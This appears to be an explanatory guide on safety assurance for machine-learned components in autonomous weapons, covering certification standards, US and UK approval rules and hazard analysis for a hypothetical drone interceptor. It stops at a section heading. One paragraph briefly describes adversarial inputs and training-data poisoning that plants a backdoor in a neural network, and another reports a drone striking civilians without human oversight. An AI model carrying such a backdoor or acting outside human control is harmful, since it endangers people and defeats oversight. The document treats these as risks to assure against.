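# Safety assurance and verification of machine-learned components in autonomous military systems

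## Learned components in military systems and why they are hard to assure

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces have begun to put such components into drones, fighter aircraft and air defences. Some are in autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Before a government fields such a system, its builders must show that it is safe enough to use, and someone who did not build it must check their evidence. Both are seeking assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has the properties its makers claim.

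Engineers already know how to assure the safety of airliner software, but their methods depend on documents that state what every part of a program must do. Learned components have no such documents, and this causes most of the difficulty in assuring them. Much of the rest arises because, in war, the enemy is trying to make the system fail.

### What the components do and how they learn

Some learned components recognise objects in sensor data. A neural network takes a camera image or a radar return and outputs a label, such as "drone" or "bird", with a score.

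Learned components also steer vehicles. US Air Force teams at Edwards Air Force Base installed learned agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, and changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The flights included mock dogfights against crewed F-16s, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, has since helped to automate the flight controls of a standard F-16 without changing the jet's core software.

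Other components choose actions. The German company Helsing (2025) reported that its Centaur agent flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter over the Baltic and gave the pilot commands to fire at a distant opponent. Centaur learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent fights simulated versions of itself and a training program strengthens whatever behaviour led to wins.

Underneath, a neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It consists of layers of nodes, as Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) set out for NASA in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. Each node takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

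output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. In an image recogniser, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels and the last produces a score for each possible label. A network may have millions of weights, and a training program sets them, not a person. The program runs labelled examples, called the training data, through the network, measures the error with a loss function, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

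Test data are examples that developers keep out of training and use to measure the finished network. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, compares testing on the training data to giving a student the exam paper with the answers. Developers usually keep another set of examples for tuning and call it validation data, but systems engineers use "validation" in an unrelated sense.

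### How engineers assure ordinary software

For systems engineers, verification means checking that a component or system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that the requirements and the system suit the real use. If a requirement sets a radar's detection range at five kilometres, a trial that measures a range of five kilometres verifies that the radar meets it. If five kilometres leaves the crew too little time to react, the radar still fails validation.

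Defence ministries use the term "test and evaluation" for planned testing and the judgements drawn from it. Developmental testing helps builders develop the system, while operational testing uses realistic conditions and real operators. The US Air Force has traditionally run the two as separate phases, returning systems that failed operational testing to developmental testing. This separation worked well for most weapons for 70 years, but the National Academies concluded in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) that it fails for AI, which needs testing and retraining throughout its life.

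The results go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree of claims with the evidence at the bottom. Dstl wants the safety case to include evidence against the system too, reasoning that a team that has found none probably hasn't looked hard enough.

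The best-known model for assuring the software itself is DO-178C, the civil aviation standard. Developers write system requirements, derive software requirements from them, then produce a design and code, recording how each step links to the one before. Reviewers check each level against the one above it. Under the checklist in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), reviewers must confirm that the software requirements are accurate, consistent, verifiable and traceable to system requirements before anyone looks at code. Testers then write their tests from the requirements rather than the code, so that if a programmer has misread a requirement, the test fails.

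Passing requirements-based tests shows that a program does what it should, but not that it does nothing else. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercised, helps to reveal such extra behaviour, because code that no requirements-based test reaches may serve no requirement. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the strict form of coverage required for the most critical aviation software. Suppose a launcher must hold fire if a friendly identification code has arrived (A) or if the crew has opened a safety switch (B). Two tests, one with only A true and one with neither true, produce both possible outcomes, but a program that ignored the switch would also pass them. The strict form requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which here means adding a test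 with only B true.

A decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 such tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For 36 inputs, that is at least 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, and Hayhurst and colleagues cite avionics code containing expressions with 36 or more inputs. NASA requires full coverage of this kind for its safety-critical software. Full coverage does not prove that the software is correct. Hayhurst and colleagues concede that nobody has found an objective test measure of software quality, and coverage is partly a substitute for one.

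### Where the chain breaks

Learned components are hard to assure from the first step, setting requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that conventional requirements are "shall" statements, whereas a network's intended behaviour emerges from its training. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, ask how such a component can be checked without an explicit specification: "what does one validate or verify against?"

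A project can still write a requirement for the component as a whole, such as distinguishing crewed aircraft from drones with no more than a given error rate. But there are no lower-level requirements that state which patterns of pixels make up an aircraft. Labelled images serve as the specification at that level, so gaps in the images leave it incomplete and wrong labels make it incorrect.

Traceability is also lost, since nobody can link a particular weight to the requirement it serves. Structural coverage can still be measured, but it is no longer useful. The code that runs a network is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and any image, even a blank one, makes the computer run all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage.

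Repairing a learned component also differs from repairing conventional software, in which a programmer can usually trace a failed test to a faulty line and correct it. If a neural network misclassifies an airliner as a drone, every line of code may be working as written. Developers can sometimes trace the error to a sparse or mislabelled part of the data, which is one reason European regulators want a record of the whole path from raw data to finished model. Fixing the error still means changing the data or the training and producing new weights. The new network may misclassify images that the old one got right, so testers have to start again.

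A neural network with fixed weights gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so randomness does not explain why it is hard to assure. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes neural networks as breaking this assumption, which is misleading for a network of this kind. Bezzecchi and colleagues are more accurate in writing that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also quotes a better description from an earlier aviation study, that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". By repeating a test on the same picture, the tester will get the same answer but learn little about how the network will handle the next picture.

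That matters most under distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a component and the data it meets in use. A recogniser trained on summer footage may do badly over snow. Engineers try to contain the problem by defining an operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather, targets, traffic and interference in which the system has to work and for which they assure it. The National Academies nevertheless treat it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data. Kroll and Berzins go further and hold that real performance is necessarily lower than laboratory estimates. That is a little too strong, since a test set can be harder than the field, but it is prudent to assume it. A change of hardware can also alter a component's outputs, because developers train on large computers and then often store the weights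 with fewer digits to fit a small computer on board.

Civil aviation has responded by keeping learned components out of the most safety-critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European regulator will at first exclude them from the two most critical classes of function, and that the first edition of ED-324, a new joint standard for machine learning, will cover only less critical classes. EUROCAE, the European standards body, still lists ED-324 as a draft, due for publication on 31 December 2026. In June 2026 a final report for the US aviation regulator, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still found uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence. Collins Aerospace has agreed a route to approval with that regulator for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, a much more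 limited role than that of the learned agents in the X-62A, which flew a fighter in close combat.

### What the military setting adds

Engineers of civilian systems can treat rare failures as a matter of chance. If a recogniser errs on one picture in 10,000 and the pictures arrive at random, the error stays rare. An enemy who finds that one picture can present it every time. Dstl describes two kinds of attack. In one, small changes to an input, invisible to a person, produce a wrong output. In the other, an attacker alters a small amount of training data to plant a backdoor, which changes the network's behaviour only in particular circumstances. An average error rate does not limit how often either attack succeeds. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), of the German research institute fortiss, warn in *Software-Defined Defence* that adversaries can undermine a safety argument that rests on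 testing alone.

Data are also harder to get. To train a recogniser of enemy drones, developers need thousands of examples in different light and weather and from different angles. Defence Blog, drawing on a company statement, reports in *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* that footage from operations is often too sensitive to move, too large for the available radio links and too slow to label by hand. Simulated pictures can fill the gap, but developers then have to show that these resemble real footage.

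A weapon's purpose also makes it hard to assure. A driverless car should hit nobody, and when in doubt it can often stop. A weapon must harm some things and not others, using the same sensor and warhead. A hypothetical base-defence interceptor, for example, must stop incoming drones without firing on crewed aircraft. A version that never fired would be safe for the aircraft but useless to the base. Missing a drone and firing on a crewed aircraft have very different consequences, and the developers must weigh them when they choose the loss function and again when they set the score at which the system may fire.

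Doing without an autonomous system also carries risk. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in September 2026 that American forces must assume autonomous systems will hunt them (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). Sofia and colleagues note that halting outside tested conditions, the classic safe response, can itself be a mission failure. These risks are a fair reason not to demand certainty, but they do little to justify fielding a system without assurance evidence, because, as Kroll and Berzins point out, a force that adopts fragile AI may lose the advantage it was seeking.

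### Safety, effectiveness, security and lawfulness

In engineering, safety concerns unintended harm. Engineers look for hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to such harm, and try to remove or control them. Effectiveness is the ability to do the job, such as stopping the drone. Security is resistance to deliberate interference. A weapon is lawful if a state can use it in accordance with international law, and the state checks this for a new weapon in a legal weapon review.

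Whether a strike on a civilian target is a failure of safety, effectiveness or security, or not a technical failure at all, depends on why it happened. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports, describes a drone that selected and struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 without real-time human oversight. If the drone mistook the station for a military vehicle, that was a safety failure, and probably a failure of effectiveness too. If a Ukrainian decoy misled it, the underlying failure was one of security. If petrol stations were on its list of targets, the drone worked as its makers intended, and the objection is legal and moral, so better safety engineering would not resolve it.

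The properties also affect one another. Raising the minimum score at which an interceptor may fire protects crewed aircraft but lets more drones through. A rule to hold fire near anything that resembles an airliner improves safety but gives the enemy a reason to build drones that resemble airliners. Deaths on the base from a missed drone matter as much as deaths aboard an aircraft shot down by mistake, yet a project will usually count the miss under effectiveness and the mistaken shot under safety. That is workable as long as somebody adds up both. Lawyers also need the engineers' error rates and the conditions under which they were measured, because they cannot judge whether a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it fails to.

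### Autonomous weapons and decision-support tools

Many military uses of AI are not autonomous weapons. A decision-support tool, for example, gives information or recommendations to a person, who decides what to do. Tucker (2026) reports on one in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. The safety case for an autonomous weapon has to rest on the machine and the limits placed on it, while the safety case for a decision-support tool rests on the machine and the person together. It therefore depends on whether that person has the time and information to reject a bad recommendation.

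People often supervise automation badly, and Kroll and Berzins list the reasons: confusing displays, fatigue from constant alarms, growing dependence on the machine, and skills that fade without practice. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a related complaint about military targeting, made at a Washington hearing in September 2026. Even a tool that does not fire weapons can lead to the wrong people being killed.

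The border between human and machine control is not sharp. Centaur controlled the Gripen's flight directly but only advised on firing. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone did so using a map that people had drawn. Small Wars Journal describes a one-off Ukrainian test of a strike with no human confirmation. Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. The drone's maker wants the rules changed and is now building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs a person only for the last step.

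## Find out which rules apply and who must approve

In the United States, the approvals a weapon needs depend on how much of the targeting a person does. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A drone ordered to destroy any tank of one model inside a marked area is therefore autonomous, even if a commander chose the area carefully.

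This test does not depend on whether a system uses machine learning. A missile that uses a neural network to home in on a ship an operator chose is semi-autonomous. A gun that picks its own targets is autonomous, even if it follows hand-written rules. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, mines, cyber tools or anything that is not a weapon system. That probably excludes a stand-alone decision-support tool, even one that recommends targets.

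### Two reviews by senior officials

An autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice unless it fits an exemption. The approvers are under secretaries of the department and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer.

| Stage | Who asks | What the project must show |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman | A design that leaves room for human judgement, keeps engagements within set times and areas, and accounts for risks to non-targets; test plans; a preliminary legal review |
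| Before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman | Test results under realistic conditions, including enemy action; training for operators; a way to monitor changes in use and input data; a completed legal review |
| After fielding | The service that owns the weapon, with the department's test officials | Tests of each change; two new senior reviews if the weapon now differs substantially from the one the officials approved |

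Before fielding, the project must also demonstrate that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. For a learned component, that usually means retraining, and fast retraining is of little use unless the team can test the new weights almost as quickly.

The directive also leaves unclear when retraining requires new reviews. A weapon needs them if its algorithms "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, but retraining can change every weight in a network without changing its structure or code. A project would benefit from agreeing with the reviewers, before the first approval, on how much retraining counts as a substantial difference.

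The directive also gives no acceptable error rate. It calls for projects to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean a weapon that never engages. One rate could hardly suit both a torpedo and an air-defence gun, but without one, each project has to propose and defend its own.

The testing rules apply to every weapon the directive covers, whether or not it needs senior review and however the department buys it. Builders must run developmental and operational tests against an adversary who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans for the largest programmes and any others it chooses to oversee. Manual 5000.101 covers how to test AI-enabled systems in the field.

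### The exemption for defending a base

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews, nor do autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. An autonomous weapon that attacks equipment under an operator's supervision is also exempt if it defends an occupied base or crewed vehicle against a sudden or massed attack, or if it defends uncrewed vehicles on operations.

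The hypothetical base-defence interceptor fits this exemption because it fires at drones, protects people on a base and has an operator supervising it. None of the senior officials has to review it, even though its worst failure would be to kill everyone aboard a crewed aircraft. The exemption makes some sense, since armed forces have used supervised air defences for decades and nobody can pick targets by hand during a mass attack. But supervision failed during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defence batteries with crews at the controls shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aviators.

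The exemption applies only to the senior reviews. The project must still test the interceptor and put it through legal review, and it should record in writing why the exemption applies, once before development and again before fielding. The interceptor must also meet the directive's definition of "supervised", which requires that an operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the interceptor reaches its target before an operator could notice an airliner on the screen and react, it does not meet the definition and needs the senior reviews.

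Even a weapon outside the exemptions can avoid review, because the deputy secretary of defense may waive it in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often officials have used either the reviews or the waiver. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, an official said he could not comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which also reasonably asked who decides that a weapon needs review. If no weapon has been reviewed, the reason may be that builders are cautious, that the exemptions are wide or that officials have waived review, and these would call for very different remedies.

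### When a project buys software in stages

The timing of the first review is clearest for large, traditional programmes, which begin formal development at a decision point called Milestone B. For other projects, the directive places the first review after a preliminary design review, at the end of a phase for maturing the technology. The software acquisition pathway, which the department created in 2020, has a planning phase and an execution phase, but no Milestone B or technology maturation phase. Its teams aim to produce usable software within a year and release new versions at least annually after that. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the default for software, including software in weapons.

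A team on this pathway could be well into training its network before anyone agrees that formal development has begun. By then it will have chosen its data, its loss function and perhaps its supplier, so a review meant to shape the design will come too late. The sensible course is to agree in writing, during planning, on a date for the first review.

The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, however the department bought it, and includes prototypes. Calling an interceptor an experiment therefore does not exempt it from the second review if a base is relying on it.

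The pathway otherwise suits learned components, but a team that plans four releases a year should expect to determine four times whether the weapon is still the one that officials approved. It will need comparable test results from each release to do so.

### The legal weapon review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires legal reviews of new weapons. Each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Australia, France and Germany are parties. The United States is not, but its own directives require legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary one before development and a completed one before fielding.

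Reviewers check whether a treaty specifically bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets. The last question depends most on engineering evidence. For example, how well the invented interceptor can tell drones from crewed aircraft depends on where it is used. It may do so reliably over an empty desert but badly beside a civil airport, where small aircraft fly low and slowly. The lawyers' approval should therefore state the conditions it covers, and these should match the operational design domain in the safety case.

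Article 36 provides weak external oversight. Each state reviews its own weapons by its own method, and the article does not require it to publish the result. The article also sets no timetable for repeating a review when software changes, which matters a good deal for learned components.

### Britain regulates the AI, whatever the weapon

British policy covers AI in general, not just autonomy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, applies to AI that the ministry develops or buys for a defence need, from object recognition in surveillance to language models in personnel offices. It excludes public search engines and low-risk office tools. A semi-autonomous missile with a learned seeker does not need senior review in the United States, but it falls fully under JSP 936, as would the hypothetical interceptor.

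The rules apply as soon as anyone sees that a project might use AI, and the team must seek legal advice at the start. Organisations within the ministry appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, and the heads of those organisations can delegate authority to them. Scrutiny increases with risk. If a team rates the risk of an AI component as major or higher, it should record why it preferred AI to existing technology and have the appropriate level of management agree. Throughout the system's life, the officials who own the risk must judge whether the evidence is adequate. The evidence must give enough confidence to justify how heavily users will rely on the system.

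In JSP 936, the ministry tells its organisations to adapt their existing processes and does not require a second safety case. It refers them to two standards that defence suppliers already use. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management, including the safety case, and 00-055 covers software and other programmable parts, including machine learning. An interceptor that flies would also have to satisfy the Military Aviation Authority.

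If the ministry buys a civilian autonomous system containing AI, one rule requires the team to identify how military conditions differ from those the makers designed for, and to test for any drop in performance. For example, a commercial system that recognises hobby drones around airports would need new tests with smoke, jamming and enemy drones painted to look like something else.

The ministry acknowledges that not all of this is achievable yet. Its cover note describes the policy as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A project that cannot meet a requirement may tailor it, provided that the team assesses and manages the added risk. This is realistic, but it means that two projects can both follow JSP 936 with very different amounts of evidence. An assessor should first ask for the list of requirements that a project tailored.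 More practical guidance has since appeared, including an AI Practitioner's Handbook in 2026. The ministry also promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

### Washington chooses speed

American policy has moved the other way since 2025. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force, which sets new timelines for AI development and stresses a "wartime footing", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits departments for Congress. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing rules not set by statute.

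That limit protects less than it might seem to. Federal law requires operational testing of major programmes before full production, but a cheap interceptor may never become a major programme. The tests and reviews in Directive 3000.09 are departmental policy, so on paper the board could waive them. Almost every test that protects a passing airliner from a weapon like the invented interceptor may therefore be open to waiver.

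The directive may change. In June 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported on National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, the president's order to speed up adoption. The memorandum gave the department 90 days to review and update the directive (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*), which put the deadline in early September. A project that starts in December 2026 should confirm which version is in force before it plans around the 2023 text.

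Approval of counter-drone weapons is changing as well. In November, Hegseth issued a corrected memo meant to reform the approvals for buying and fielding them, which *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes as historically lengthy. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth has also ordered a new portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, so a team may answer to someone new.

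In May 2025, Hegseth ordered a staff cut of about half at the office that oversees operational testing, and the latest Pentagon budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

In a January speech quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Hegseth complained of committee cycles lasting months and years, and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His argument is strong for base defence, where soldiers may die waiting for an interceptor to be approved. Critics answer that AI weapons can behave unpredictably, endanger soldiers and civilians, and make wars escalate faster. The department's own 2022 plan for responsible AI offers another reply. According to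 GAO, the plan presented trust as a way to speed adoption, because commanders hesitate to use what they do not trust.

The need for speed is a better reason to remove duplicate approvals than to remove testers. As long as the tests remain compulsory, halving the staff who oversee them will probably make projects wait longer. If the department drops the tests instead, it will field systems sooner but discover their failures in combat.

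### What Congress and the UN may add

Several senators want to put the reviews into law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S.4697) in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026. It would keep the two senior reviews, make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, require tests in which experts try to fool the AI, and set up a central record of failures.

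The bill would also narrow the base-defence exemption. A supervised defensive weapon would need full review if its firing zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure, and the officials would have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings. The invented interceptor would stay exempt in an empty desert but presumably not beside a civil airport. This improves on the present exemption because it ties the review to who might be hit by mistake.

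Another clause in the bill may be harder to comply with. An uncrewed platform that loses communications must not select targets that no operator had already chosen. This would stop a disconnected weapon from seeking new targets unsupervised, but an enemy could then disable the defence by jamming the link. A project would have to show either that its link survives jamming or that the base has another defence if the link fails.

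The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence act, finished in June, mostly follows a different bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law, require weapons to record how they selected targets, and require data collection on failures and near misses. It would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against adversaries who adapt. The department, meanwhile, proposes to cut most of that office's funding.

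On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on. One section covers standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones, so the maker of a real interceptor should read it closely. The bill binds no project until it becomes law. Once a review requirement becomes law, the department can no longer rewrite it by memo.

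International rules for autonomous weapons are further off. The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that governments meeting at the UN in Geneva had agreed to start work on them. Experts have two years to draft the rules, and nobody has decided whether they will be binding. For now, a project's international obligations come from the existing laws of war.

### Ten projects under audit

A GAO survey gives some evidence of how well projects follow existing guidance. GAO asked ten parts of the department, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents. Six respondents had identified risks in operational use, and four said their requirements did not align with the department's six tenets of responsible AI, as NPR reports. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their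 system after deployment. The other seven expected monitoring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and GAO warns that the ten it surveyed cannot represent them. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. GAO did not choose them at random, so even that range does not apply. The survey ended in August 2025, five months before the new strategy, so it cannot show whether the push for speed has made matters better or worse.

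A survey this small can establish that a problem exists. When GAO surveyed the projects, respondents for at least three did not know whether monitoring would follow deployment. A weapon's builders should settle that while they can still design the sensors and data links for it. Six projects had identified risks, which is less worrying than it sounds because a safety team is supposed to find them. The four that had identified none deserve at least as much attention, though some of the projects were at an early stage.

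Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The rules are stricter for weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in a weapon to be consistent with the 2022 plan that spells out those tenets. A weapon project whose requirements ignore the tenets therefore also conflicts with the directive.

The findings about staff do not depend on a sample. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) highlights two practical complaints from the survey: the Marine Corps could not use the department's responsible-AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force found that suppliers'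 proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. A project team can address the second complaint by making access to training data and test results a condition of the purchase contract, since the supplier has little reason to agree to it after the sale.

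## Turn hazards into safety requirements

Once engineers know which rules apply to a project, they have to turn "safe enough" into requirements that a tester can check. For a learned component, each requirement has to state an error rate and the conditions under which it holds, because nobody can write rules for individual pixels. Engineers derive these requirements by working backwards from the harm they want to prevent.

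### Describe where the system has to work

An operational design domain is useful only if someone can tell whether the system is inside it. An operator can check "visibility above three kilometres, measured at the runway" but not "good weather". For the hypothetical base-defence interceptor, the description should cover the surrounding airspace, light and weather, the drones it must stop, the jamming it must withstand, and the crewed aircraft that pass. The crewed aircraft need the most detail, because if the entry reads only "civil traffic", developers may train the recogniser on airliners and forget gliders, crop-sprayers and hovering helicopters.

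The domain also determines what data the developers need. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) specifies the data for a ship's learned collision-avoidance system. The specification covers object classes and definitions, weather, geographic areas and backgrounds. It also includes rules for labelling, with independent annotators and random checks.

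Six types of crewed aircraft, five kinds of weather, four lighting conditions and three backgrounds make 360 combinations. If 20,000 crewed aircraft pass the hypothetical base each year, each combination appears 56 times on average, but a rare one, such as a glider at dusk in snow, may never appear. The developers must decide which rare combinations to simulate and which to exclude.

Barker and colleagues recommend starting within narrow limits and relaxing them as evidence accumulates. Excluding conditions is easier for a ferry than for a weapon, because an enemy who learns that the interceptor does not work in fog will attack in fog. The description should therefore also state what protects the base when conditions fall outside the domain.

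### Trace how the harm could happen

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding how a system could cause harm, even if none of its parts breaks. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. For the invented interceptor, these are deaths aboard a crewed aircraft and deaths on the base from a drone that gets through. They then name the hazards that could lead to those losses, and diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Next they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that could lead to a hazard. They ask why each might occur and turn the answers into safety requirements.

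The US Missile Defense Agency applied STPA to its ballistic missile defences. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, demonstrate the method on a fictional missile interceptor. For every command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or stopped too soon. One command, "fire enable", allows a launch station to accept launch instructions. If it is missing, no missile launches, which may be bad for the mission but cannot cause an accidental launch. If it comes too early, a second error could launch a missile. In another example, the launch station arms a real interceptor when it is supposed to be connected to a simulator.

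The same questions for two commands in the invented base-defence interceptor give these results:

| Problem | "Launch", from the fire-control computer | "Veto", from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A drone reaches the base | The interceptor hits a crewed aircraft |
| Given wrongly | The interceptor pursues a crewed aircraft | A drone reaches the base |
| Badly timed | The interceptor leaves before an aircraft's identification code arrives | The veto comes too late for the interceptor to turn away |
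| Stopped too soon | Does not apply to a single message | The operator lifts the veto while the aircraft is still in range |

A late veto might happen because the screen shows the label "drone" but not the camera picture. The remedy is to require the display to show the picture, which a team that studied only the neural network would have missed. Each new safeguard then needs the same analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. In the interceptor, a run-time monitor could likewise block shots at real drones.

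Older methods concentrate on failures. In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Pereira and colleagues object that the method doesn't help engineers choose those events, so the result depends on the analyst's experience. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) uses fault trees to study AI aids in air and missile defence. Its ship-defence scenario links training data both to attacks on non-hostile targets and to enemy attacks that get through, a useful finding that depended on the team thinking to include training data.

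Slides from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, describe a spacecraft whose software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface because it had wrongly registered a landing. The slides class such cases as "unsafe but not unreliable" and recommend STPA for them. Leveson and Thomas report in the *STPA Handbook* that, in all the comparisons they knew of, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more. They are promoting their own method, so the claim deserves some caution, but asking about every command, as STPA does, makes it easier to spot accidents in which nothing breaks.

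Pereira and colleagues also see an advantage in the analysis having a clear end, which comes when analysts have examined every control action. But the analysis covers only the actions in the diagram. If the diagram omits the people who label the training images, the analysts will never ask what happens when those people mislabel a helicopter. Engineers should therefore include data collection and training in the diagram as controls on the learned component. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts must also reinterpret the steps of STPA when the controller is a network trained by reinforcement learning.

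STPA also cannot predict how often a learned component will make a dangerous error, or under what conditions. It can establish that mistaking a crewed aircraft for a drone is dangerous, but not which aircraft the network will mistake or in what light. Barker and colleagues find that STPA often lacks a way to turn its results into verifiable requirements for AI.

### Look for conditions that defeat a working system

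Carmakers address part of this problem with ISO 21448, a standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers cases such as a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun even though its camera works and its software has no bugs. Engineers look for limits in the sensors and algorithms, and for "triggering conditions" that turn those limits into hazards. They also consider foreseeable misuse.

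SOTIF divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers make known hazardous situations safer by changing the design or restricting how the system is used. They search for unknown ones through simulation and trials, and must then argue that the remaining risk is small enough. For the hypothetical interceptor, triggering conditions might include a powered paraglider, whose engine and size resemble a drone's, or a helicopter hovering head-on. Foreseeable misuse might include leaving the weapon armed during an air show.

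*Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) applies both methods to a naval camera system, using STPA for malfunctions and SOTIF for unsuitable environments. This division is too narrow for STPA, which also covers accidents without malfunctions. In practice, STPA is better at finding dangerous interactions among machines and people, so it would probably identify the operator whose veto comes too late. SOTIF is better at finding the conditions in which a sensor or network reaches its limits, so it would probably identify the paraglider.

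SOTIF analysis needs an extra step for military use, because ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to other standards and an enemy may create triggering conditions on purpose. The team should ask whether an enemy could produce each condition on its list, and how difficult that would be.

### Rank the hazards

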